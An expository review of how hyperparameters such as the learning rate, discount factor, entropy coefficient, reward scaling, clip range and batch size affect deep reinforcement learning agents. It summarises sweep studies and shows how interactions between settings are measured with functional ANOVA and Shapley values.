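The researchers also checked how often the defaults fell within the range that held most of the good values for a new environment. The new defaults did 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm. The library's defaults did 33% to 63% of the time, no better than values drawn at random (52% to 63%). Good values therefore overlap considerably between environments, even though the most important setting often changes.

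### Which settings need retuning

A setting can matter a great deal and still need no retuning if the same value works everywhere. Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied whether the best value for one situation remains the best in another.

Retuning an agent's settings can change which agent wins a comparison. In 2019, researchers reported that their agent, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on Atari when agents had only 100,000 steps of practice per game. Rainbow's settings had come from a benchmark with hundreds of times more practice. Other researchers kept its algorithm but retuned the settings for the shorter benchmark, and the resulting agent, Data Efficient Rainbow (DER), beat SimPLe. DER updates its network at every step, for example, while Rainbow updates every four steps.

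Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran about 108,000 training runs to test the settings of DER and of DrQ(ε), a version of DQN developed for the same short benchmark. The settings included batch size, learning rate, network width and depth, and activation function. They trained both agents on 26 Atari games with five seeds per value, once for 100,000 steps and once for 10 million.

They summarised the results in a measure called the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score. For each situation, such as a game, they ranked the values of a setting by final performance. Values whose results overlapped within the margin of error received averaged ranks. They then took the gap between each value's highest and lowest rank across situations, divided it by the largest possible gap, and averaged over the values:

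THC = averageₕ [ (highest rank of h − lowest rank of h) / (number of values − 1) ]

One of their examples has a setting with three values and five games:

| Value | Ranks in the five games | Gap | Gap divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

The THC score is 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83. A score of 0 would mean the ranking never changed, and a high score means the setting probably needs retuning. One game can affect the score a lot. Value A ranked first in three of the five games, but its last place in the fifth gave it the largest possible gap.

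The best values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, and all THC scores for this comparison were below 0.5. In the long runs, the batch size and the update horizon (the number of steps of real rewards the agent counts before relying on its own value estimate) had the highest scores. But both agents descend from DQN, so this result does not show that settings would carry over from DQN to PPO.

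The best values mostly did not carry over from short to long training, even with the same agent and games. Updating the network at every step was best in short runs, but updating it every six steps was much better in long ones. An update horizon of about 10 worked best in short runs, while for DER a horizon of 1 was best in long ones. Convolutional layers at a quarter of their usual width were the worst choice in short runs and the best in long ones.

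The most surprising change was in the best value of ε, a setting in the Adam optimiser that developers rarely adjust. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides the change to each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients are, plus ε, a small constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. (This is unrelated to the ε that sets how often DQN acts at random.) Values below 0.00015 were best in short runs, but the best value in long runs was about 0.015, a hundred times the default. When ε is large compared with the running estimate, it largely cancels Adam's adjustment for each weight, making Adam behave more like an older, simpler optimiser. The study did not establish why this helps in long runs.

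*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) found that the ranking of algorithms also changes with the amount of data, and that this had led earlier research to wrong conclusions. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best strength of the entropy bonus was consistent across computing budgets. The study used A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does, and the researchers searched again for the best batch size and learning rate at each budget.

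The best values varied most between games. For DrQ(ε) in long runs, a batch size of 4 was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and worst in nearly all the other games. In Gopher, changing DER's update horizon from 10 to 1 increased the return about 28-fold, and changing the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased it fivefold. Both increases are probably larger than those to expect in other games, because the researchers chose Gopher as a striking example and used only five seeds. The batch-size reversals are better evidence that the best values depend on the game, because they recur across many games.

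Part of the difference between the three comparisons comes from the THC score itself. As situations are added, the gap between a value's highest and lowest rank can grow but never shrink. The comparison between games covers 26 situations, while each of the others covers two. Some of the extra inconsistency between games would therefore appear even if games differed no more than training lengths do.

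### Earlier sweeps of PPO

Two studies from 2020 showed that seemingly minor choices could determine how well PPO and other on-policy methods work. On-policy methods learn from data that the current policy has just collected.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and varied more than 50 choices. When they drew all the choices at random, hardly any agents learned, because one bad value is usually enough to ruin a run and having so many choices makes a bad value likely. If each of 50 choices had an independent 5% chance of ruining a run, only about 8% of runs would survive.

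The researchers therefore divided the choices into eight groups, such as network design and advantage estimation. They varied one group at a time and left everything else at values known to work. The learning rate was in every group, because they expected it to interact with many other choices. They rated each value by the 95th percentile of the scores from all configurations that contained it. This is roughly the performance a developer could expect after fixing that value and trying about 20 random configurations of the rest of the group.

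The learning rate had a strong effect, although 0.0003 worked well on all five robots. The discount factor was among the most important settings, and the researchers recommended tuning it for each task. The number of steps the agent collected before each round of learning also mattered.

The most surprising finding was how much the policy's starting point mattered, which papers rarely mentioned. Agents learned faster if their first actions were small, varied little and hardly depended on what they observed. Developers can achieve most of this by making the initial weights in the last layer of the policy network 100 times smaller. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, smaller initial weights in this layer raised performance by 66%.

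Other choices made little difference. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties clearly helped on only one robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the carefully chosen initial policy already provided enough exploration, and that PPO's clipping range already limited how fast the policy could change. An option can therefore look useless in a sweep because another part of the configuration has the same effect.

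Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO outperformed its predecessor, TRPO. Both limit how far the policy can change in one update. TRPO does so with an explicit constraint, and PPO with its band. But the standard PPO program also contained nine details that its paper hardly mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each average:

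| Algorithm | Code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | with | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | with | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On all three robots, the details had a larger maximum effect than the choice of algorithm. On Hopper, the details raised TRPO's return by about 420, while switching between the algorithms changed the return by at most 99. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO. However, the researchers searched for the best set of details for TRPO, so some of its gain may come from the extra tuning.

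Engstrom and colleagues tested four training details in all 16 combinations, tuning the learning rate for each. The best results required rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and using a particular method to set the initial weights. Limiting how far the value estimates can move in one update was not necessary, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it even reduced performance.

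The researchers also removed PPO's band and tuned everything else. These agents did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. They did much better than the agents Schulman and colleagues had trained using PPO without any limit, probably in part because their learning rate was five to seven and a half times smaller than standard PPO's, so each update changed the policy less.

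Most sweeps measure only the return, but this study also tracked how far the policy moved with each update on Humanoid. When the algorithm used the details that its paper barely described, this distance rose until the middle of training and then fell, whereas without them it kept rising.

Later work supports the main conclusion that settings can matter as much as the algorithm. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied teams of agents on 18 tasks. In nine of them, changing a single setting improved performance more than switching to another algorithm. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies, one of which greatly improved DQN just by changing its optimiser to Adam.

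Later work has also supported the importance of the learning rate and discount factor. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) identifies them as the most influential of the settings its algorithms shared.

Several other findings from 2020 have held up less well. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the value of Adam's ε made no difference, but it turned out to be one of the most important settings to retune in long Atari runs. They also found that normalising observations was crucial on four of their five robots, while normalising advantages hardly mattered. Adkins and colleagues later found nearly the reverse for PPO. The two studies used different tasks and default settings, so each result may be correct under its own conditions.

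### Why no universal ranking exists

These sweeps disagree partly because they measure different things. A bad learning rate ruins training, but 0.0003 worked on all five robots in the 2020 sweep, so a developer moving from one to another could leave it alone. A setting can also matter little in one sweep and be worth retuning in another. In the 2020 sweep, λ worked well at 0.9 on every robot, and tuning it for each one brought at most modest gains. Yet in the tests by Adkins and colleagues, λ was the setting most worth retuning for plain PPO.

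Rankings of settings, like measures of sensitivity, depend on the range of values searched. Obando-Ceron and colleagues listed learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, while Omi and colleagues stopped at 0.01. Almost any setting will look important if its range includes absurd values. There is no neutral way to make the ranges for different settings equally wide, because there is no standard for what change in the discount factor is equivalent to a tenfold change in the learning rate.

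Many settings exist in only some algorithms. PPO, for example, has no replay memory, and the threshold in CQL is specific to that algorithm. Even a shared setting can have different roles, as batch size does in algorithms that reuse old data and those that don't. Sweeps that change one setting at a time also miss interactions between settings.

Finally, nearly all these results concern the score and not how an agent earns it, and none of the sweeps included language models.

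The evidence therefore supports separate lists for each family of algorithms and type of task:

| Algorithms and tasks | Settings that stood out | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and similar methods, simulated robots | learning rate, discount factor | Strong: a sweep of 250,000 agents (Andrychowicz and colleagues), with support from later work |
| PPO and similar methods, simulated robots | initial policy | Moderate: two studies from 2020 agree that the initial weights matter, but they tested different changes |
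| PPO and similar methods, simulated robots | normalisation of observations and advantages | Conflicting: large sweeps disagree about both |
| Relatives of DQN, Atari | batch size, update horizon, update period, Adam's ε | Moderate: 108,000 runs (Obando-Ceron and colleagues), but only two closely related agents |
| Offline algorithms, Atari | learning rate | Strong for CQL and Decision Transformer, weak for BCQ, which barely learned (Omi and colleagues) |
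| Offline algorithms, continuous control | a different setting for most algorithms | Moderate: 57 datasets, but the leading setting often changes between them (Omi and colleagues) |

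## Settings that change the goal: discount factor, exploration bonus and reward scale

The learning rate and the discount factor both stood out in the sweeps of PPO, but only the discount factor can change which policy is best. It is part of the quantity the agent maximises, whereas the learning rate affects which policy training reaches. An entropy bonus and reward clipping can also change which policy is best. If such a setting makes the wrong policy optimal, better training only brings the agent closer to that policy.

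*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) uses the term "learning metric" for the quantity an agent maximises, which is usually a discounted sum of rewards. Researchers mostly report a different quantity, the performance metric, such as the total score in a game of limited length. The metric gap is the score that even a perfectly trained agent would lose because the two metrics differ.

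In practice, settings that change the goal overlap with those that change how the agent learns. A new discount factor may leave the best policy unchanged and only make it easier or harder to find. An entropy bonus that fades to zero during training affects how the agent learns more than it affects the final goal.

### The discount factor

A discount factor γ weights successive rewards by 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The horizon is only a rough guide to how far ahead the agent plans, because rewards beyond it still count.

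Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait 20 steps for 10 points. With discount factor γ, the later reward is worth 10γ²⁰ now, so the two options are worth the same when γ = 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.891.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Present worth of 10 points after 20 steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 0.12 | take 1 point now |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.22 | wait |
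| 0.99 | 100 steps | 8.18 | wait |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.89, a perfectly trained agent takes the single point, which is a tenth of the available score. Raising γ to 0.9 makes it choose the larger reward instead, and raising it further to 0.99 doesn't change that choice.

The discount factor that best serves the real goal depends on the task, and it is not always the highest one. Van Seijen and colleagues built small grid worlds in which an agent has 12 steps to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and worked out the best policy for each discount factor. In one world, the agent had to accept a small loss to reach a large reward, and high values did best. In another, low values did best because they led the agent to take the nearer, smaller reward first, which left time to collect everything, while high values sent it to the large reward first and it ran out of time. In a third,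 wind could blow the agent into a bad object, and middle values best balanced that risk against a long detour.

### Why a lower discount factor can help learning

Agents estimate the value of a situation partly from their own estimates for later situations, so errors in later estimates spread to earlier ones, especially when data are scarce. A lower discount factor (γ) reduces how much of each error spreads, but it also makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards.

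Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise for a basic method of learning values. Lowering the discount factor from the task's own value, γₑ, to γ produces exactly the same updates as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large value estimates:

penalty = λ·V(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ) / (2γ)

The equivalence also requires rescaling the rewards and the learning rate. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. Such a penalty is a regulariser, which discourages the agent from fitting chance features of a small dataset.

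The idea was tested on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds and on simulated robots. In the grid worlds, a lower discount factor gave clearly better value estimates when the dataset was small, even though the estimates were compared with true values computed at a discount factor of 0.99. It helped less when the data covered some situations far more than others, because the penalty it imposes has little effect on situations the agent rarely sees. The robot agents trained for at most 200,000 steps and were scored on undiscounted return, averaged over 20 seeds. Discount factors around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower ones were generally better with fewer. The pattern varied widely between robots, so it suggests which way to adjust the discount factor but not by how much.

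Studies of other kinds of learning support the same conclusion. In *POMRL* (2022), agents estimated a model of their environment from 5 to 50 samples per task, and the best effective horizon grew with the number of samples. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a performance bound in which a lower γ reduces the error from limited data but biases the policy. A lower value is therefore better suited to datasets that are small or cover the relevant actions poorly. The best discount factor can also rise as an agent gathers data.

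A low discount factor (γ) can also make learning harder, even when it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Van Seijen and colleagues showed this with a chain of 50 positions in which always moving left was optimal at every γ. Agents that stored a separate value for each position learned to do this at every γ, but agents that shared values between neighbouring positions, as neural networks do, failed when γ was below a certain threshold. The threshold was higher for agents that shared more.

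The researchers concluded that low discount factors hinder learning because the differences in value between good and bad actions become too unequal across positions. At γ = 0.8, a reward 50 steps away is worth about 1/70,000 as much as an immediate one, and a single network has to represent both. Multiplying all rewards by 100 did not help, so the small size of the differences did not seem to be the problem. When the researchers trained agents on the logarithm of the values, which evens out the differences, low discount factors worked much better.

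### Discounting in language models

With the usual discount factor of 1, a language model that gets a single reward at the end earns the same for a correct answer of any length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that with a discount factor below 1, a short correct answer earns more than a long one.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used a discount factor, γ, to shorten models' reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes before its answer). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average response from Qwen2.5 7B fell from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B wrote 13% less at about the same accuracy.

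For each model, the researchers chose the discount factor that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training. The result therefore shows that a good value exists, but not that every value is safe. With a smaller model, lower values kept shortening responses but could reduce accuracy. When the researchers applied the discount to the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

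Their theory explains why a mild discount can be harmless. If the number of possible policies is finite, there is a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor, and the same policies are optimal for every γ between that threshold and 1. These policies have the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful answers. The threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is right 91% of the time in 200 tokens and another is right 90% of the time in 100. The less accurate policy is optimal when γ is below about 0.99989.

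### The entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus, the most common exploration bonus, the agent maximises the expected value of:

Σ γᵗ · [ rₜ + α·H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

Here H is the entropy, or spread, of π(·|sₜ), the set of probabilities that the policy gives to its actions in situation sₜ. The coefficient α sets how much the spread is worth relative to reward. Without the bonus, if the agent can observe everything relevant, there is always an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same situation. With the bonus, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, including future bonuses. For two actions with values of 1 and 0, the result is:

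| Coefficient α | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 52% |

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that as the entropy weight α approaches zero, the agent's policy approaches an ordinary optimal policy that gives equal probability to any actions that tie for best.

An entropy bonus spreads the agent's choices over more actions. This helps exploration because the agent keeps trying actions that currently look slightly worse and can discover that its estimates were wrong. It can also make the finished policy more robust. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then placed a barrier in the way. The agent trained without the bonus always used one route and almost always hit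 the barrier, while the agent trained with it had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

Proofs also show that an entropy bonus protects a policy against some changes to its environment, and that policies with more entropy tolerate larger changes. However, this protection requires a fairly large bonus coefficient. The guarantee also applies to a somewhat different reward from the one used in training, so a developer who wants it for a particular task has to train on a more pessimistic version of that task's reward.

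A large coefficient can also make a bad policy optimal. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) demonstrates this with a two-step task in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 point and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point.

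With α = 1, the entropy bonus makes the bad state worth more than the good one. The entropy of actions spread evenly over a range is the logarithm of the range's width. The good state requires actions within a range of 0.2, so it is worth about 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.6. The bad state allows the full range of 2, so it is worth about −1 + ln 2, or −0.3. SAC includes future entropy in its values, so it learned to enter the bad state, while PPO learned to enter the good one. More exploration would not have corrected SAC, because it had already found the optimum of its objective. At α = 0.5, the good state would be worth more than the bad one, at about 0.2 compared with −0.7.

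Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulated quadrotor. SAC learned to follow a path under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, where PPO succeeded. The researchers' explanation is that flight needs precise actions at critical moments, and SAC's entropy bonus penalises that precision. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the bonus caused the failure, but the researchers' analysis of the learned values supports their explanation.

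Many programs now adjust α automatically. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes the usual method, which keeps the policy's entropy close to a target. The developer then chooses the target instead of α, and the agent's objective changes whenever α does. Developers can also lower α gradually. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) explains that training with a fixed bonus does not generally converge to the optimum of the original objective, whereas lowering α to zero can lead back to it. The speed of the decrease then mainly affects the course of training.

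### Clipping and scaling rewards

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 makes both worth 1, so the agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that counting rewards happens to suit the design of many Atari games. In other tasks, counting rewards could be a poor substitute for the real objective.

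Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, aimed to remove reward clipping but keep its benefit to the optimiser. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the running average and spread of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on rescaled versions of them. Whenever the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that predictions on the original scale stay the same. Gradient size determines how much the network changes at each update. With raw rewards, typical gradient sizes differed between most games by a factor of over a million. Pop-Art reduced that factor to less than a hundred, so one learning rate could suit many games.

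The Pop-Art agent, trained on unclipped scores, played differently from the agent trained on clipped scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts, while the clipped agent treated them like pellets. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership to reach the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot anything that moved. The clipped agent's approach was safer, however, and earned more points in Time Pilot in the long run. The researchers partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to considering rewards within about a dozen seconds.

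Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. The median improvement was only 0.4%, but the mean was 34% because scores in some games changed enormously. Reporting only the median would therefore have hidden most of the change in behaviour.

Later agents depended less on reward clipping. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained with Pop-Art on all 57 Atari games reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without it. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that large Atari agents later tended to use target compression, which shrinks large values with a non-linear function and had performed significantly better than Pop-Art.

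Multiplying every reward by the same positive number can ruin training, even though it preserves the order of the returns. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested this on Catch, a simple game, with scores normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. With rewards 1,000 times larger, A2C scored 0.002 and A2C with Pop-Art scored 0.996. Pop-Art did not solve the problem when rewards were 1,000 times smaller, as both scored close to zero.

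Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule discovered by an automated search. It scored at least 0.8 at every reward scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the original. This range depended on the task and was only half as wide in a longer version of the game. When Luo repeatedly erased the rule's memory of earlier updates, it no longer worked with the smaller rewards.

Scaling the rewards also changes the goal if the objective contains an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient α. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by 10. In a single decision between the two actions in the table above, with α = 1, this would raise the probability of the better action from 73% to over 99.99%. The same applies to a KL penalty. A developer who rescales rewards to stabilise training also needs to rescale these coefficients to keep the agent's objective the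 same.

### Tuning the goal by its score

Hyperparameter sweeps usually treat all these settings like any others. Obando-Ceron and colleagues, for example, listed the discount factor and reward clipping alongside batch size and learning rate. In long runs, a discount factor of 0.99 was best for DER in a dozen Atari games but worst in Private Eye. In Gopher, lowering it to 0.9 raised the return about 4.5-fold.

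The shorter horizon may have improved the Gopher score by making the values easier to learn or by making a better strategy optimal, and the score alone does not show which. Researchers could distinguish these by recording the rewards in test episodes and calculating both agents' returns with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent trained at 0.9 had the higher return, the agent trained at 0.99 had failed to maximise its own objective, and the lower discount factor had helped learning. If the agent trained at 0.9 had a lower return but a higher total score, the change of goal had caused the improvement.

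The distinction matters when a developer reuses the winning configuration or cares how the agent plays. A developer who ran a sweep on Time Pilot and chose the configuration with the most points would choose reward clipping and get an agent that ignores the mothership. That agent would be a poor choice if the developer wanted it to advance through the levels, and more training on clipped rewards would not give it an incentive to advance.

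## How settings interact

Two settings interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The reward scale and the entropy coefficient interact because rescaling the rewards changes the best policy unless the coefficient changes in proportion. Developers can work out this interaction from the objective, but they have to find most others by experiment.

### Splitting the variance

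The standard tool for measuring interactions is functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) traces it to older methods for finding out which inputs drive the output of a mathematical model. It splits V, the variance of performance across all configurations, into parts that belong to single settings, pairs, triples and so on:

V = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + Σ Vᵢⱼₖ + …

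The main effect of setting i, Vᵢ, depends on its marginal means. The marginal mean mᵢ(x) is the average performance of all configurations in which setting i has the value x. If m is the average over all configurations, then:

Vᵢ = averageₓ [ (mᵢ(x) − m)² ]

The joint effect of settings i and j is what remains of their combined influence after subtracting both main effects:

Vᵢⱼ = averageₓ,ᵧ [ (mᵢⱼ(x, y) − mᵢ(x) − mⱼ(y) + m)² ]

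Dividing each part by V gives shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a developer tests two values of PPO's clip range, which is the width of its band, and two values for the number of passes over each batch. With both low, the agent learns too slowly. With both high, each batch changes the policy too much. These are invented scores:

| | Few passes | Many passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow clip range | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
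| Wide clip range | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every score is 0.3 away from the overall average, so the variance is 0.09. All the marginal means are 0.5, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. Both settings would rank as unimportant by marginal effect, although the right combination quadruples the score. The rank correlations that Omi and colleagues used would also be zero.

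Changing one setting at a time misleads in the opposite direction, by suggesting that both changes help. With a narrow clip range and few passes, the score is 0.2. Either widening the clip range or increasing the number of passes raises it to 0.8, but doing both leaves it at 0.2.

Sweeps rarely cover every combination of settings. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes the usual solution, which is to fit a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to the tested configurations and split the variance of its predictions. The result depends on how well the forest predicts performance.

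Rare failures can also account for most of the variance. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a few combinations of several settings gave very large errors. Single settings and pairs therefore explained little of the variance, which suggested interactions among three or more settings, but calculating those required too much computation. Analysing only the best configurations gave a more useful estimate.

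### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are settings, and the payout is the difference in score between a reference configuration and a new one. A setting's Shapley value is the average change in score from switching it to its new value, taken over every possible order of switching the settings. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used method that applies this idea to a model's predictions.

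In the example, suppose both settings move from low to high. Whichever setting is switched first, the first switch adds 0.6 and the second subtracts 0.6, so both Shapley values are zero. The interaction is the final score minus the two scores after a single switch plus the starting score, or 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −1.2. If only the clip range moves to high while the other setting stays low, its Shapley value is 0.6. Shapley values thus explain a particular change, while functional ANOVA describes the whole range of configurations. *Design Choices That Matter* (2026) preferred functional ANOVA partly for this reason.

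*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to measure how much a developer can gain by tuning. It assigns each group of settings the best score a developer can reach by tuning only that group and leaving the rest at their defaults. If both defaults in the example are low, tuning either setting raises the score to 0.8, and tuning both raises it no further. Each setting then has a Shapley value of 0.3, and the interaction is −0.6 because the second setting is redundant. If the defaults already score 0.8, the Shapley values and the interaction are all zero. Effective hyperparameter dimensionality is also a practical measure, because it counts how many settings need retuning for each environment.

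Wever and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in training a small language model without reinforcement learning. An automatic search had improved performance mainly by changing the learning rate, but tuning the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, could have brought a similar improvement. So the setting that a successful search changes may not be the only one that could have helped.

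### Interactions in simulated robots

*Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* examined how settings affect a policy's transfer from one physics simulator to another. The researchers studied PPO, A2C, SAC and DDPG on four robot tasks, varying four settings for each algorithm. DDPG learns action values from a replay memory and trains a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation. For each algorithm, task and direction of transfer, the researchers drew 100 configurations and ran each with three seeds. This produced 9,600 agents, each trained for 100,000 steps.

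The outcome was the generalisation gap, which is the return in the training simulator minus the return in the other simulator. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the gap from the configuration, then used SHAP to divide its predictions among the settings and pairs of settings. Negative SHAP values mean a smaller predicted gap.

The strongest interaction was between the learning rate and the discount factor in DDPG, at −3.66. Learning rates of 0.006 to 0.01 with discount factors below 0.88 gave gaps close to zero, while learning rates below 0.004 with discount factors above 0.92 gave some gaps of more than 400. The researchers think that slow learning and a long horizon together overfit the policy to one simulator. These two settings hardly interacted in the other three algorithms. In PPO, the learning rate interacted with the clip range, at −1.94. Both interaction values are small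 compared with gaps of several hundred points, perhaps because each summarises many configurations and effects with opposite signs cancel.

A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. A robot that immediately falls over in both simulators has a gap near zero, while one with a return of 3,000 in the first and 2,500 in the second has a gap of 500 and is far more useful. The study selected configurations by the gap alone and did not report their returns, so it does not show that they perform well.

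The configurations predicted to transfer best may not produce the most capable agents. The one ranked best used A2C with a discount factor of 0.816, which gives an effective horizon of about five steps, and a learning rate more than 20 times the 0.0003 that worked in the sweep by Andrychowicz and colleagues. The one ranked worst used SAC with a discount factor of 0.989. On the simulated cheetah, the trained agent closest to that configuration had a gap of 5,175 between its returns in the two simulators. Unless its return in the second simulator was far below zero, it must have earned thousands of points in the first. The configuration ranked worst may therefore have produced some of the best runners. The interactions are evidence about what changes the gap, but a developer who wants a capable robot would need to analyse the return in the second simulator.

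### Learning rate and batch size

Each update follows a gradient averaged over a batch of samples. A larger batch makes this average less noisy, while a larger learning rate amplifies whatever noise remains. For ordinary supervised learning, *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derived an approximate scale for the noise:

g ≈ ηN / B

Here η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. If one level of noise is best, doubling the learning rate requires doubling the batch size. In the experiments, the best batch size did rise in proportion to the learning rate. The good configurations lie along a diagonal of the grid, so the best value of each setting depends on the other.

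The same logic partly applies to reinforcement learning. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that increasing the batch size acts much like lowering the learning rate. But the optimiser also matters. In *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two variants of DQN trained with Adam did not need a new learning rate when the batch size changed.

For agents with a replay memory, the number of updates per step of new experience is a third setting in this interaction. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) found that the best batch size and the best learning rate both fall as this number rises. Frequent updates can make the network overfit the stored data and gradually lose its ability to learn. Developers can also treat this problem by resetting parts of the network. The relationship was regular enough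 for the researchers to fit a power law to small runs and use it to choose settings for larger ones. When settings interact by a known rule, developers have much less tuning to do, because they can tune one setting and calculate the others.

Such rules have limits. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines a training method as approximately batch-size invariant if adjusting other settings can keep performance about the same when the batch size changes. It treats this invariance as a local property, so the developer has to work out the adjustments again for a different model, dataset, reward or stage of training.

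### Clip range and passes over the data

When PPO makes its first update on a new batch, the current policy is still the one that collected the data, so the ratio between new and old action probabilities is exactly 1 and the clip range has no effect. Further updates move the ratios towards the limits of the clip range, so the range matters more when the agent makes more passes over each batch. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that a clip range chosen for fresh data may fail on data from an older policy.

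*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studied this interaction in a walking task with 512 different robot bodies. With weak limits on the policy and many passes, performance stopped improving early, although the policy kept changing a lot. The agent was jumping around a good policy without settling on it. With strong limits and few passes, it learned too slowly. This is the pattern in the two-by-two example, although real scores are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

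A single large update can also push a sample's probability ratio well outside the clip range, because clipping stops that sample's gradient only after the ratio has left the range. Even with a clip range of zero, extra passes over the data sometimes helped, probably because the optimiser's momentum kept moving the policy.

The amount of data collected between policy changes interacts with both settings. Agents with larger batches tolerated weaker limits, because their larger steps followed more reliable estimates. But Beukman and colleagues compared agents after equal numbers of policy changes, so those with larger batches had also seen more data.

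When the limit on policy changes was too weak, performance was poor at every learning rate, so tuning the learning rate could not replace the limit. Roughly the same learning rate was best at every strength of the limit. In this test, the researchers varied the limit by changing the age of the policy that PPO stays close to, which works much like changing the clip range. The SHAP study did find an interaction between the learning rate and the clip range, but it measured the gap between simulators rather than success at the task, and how strongly two settings interact can depend on the outcome measured.

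### Reward weights and hyperparameters

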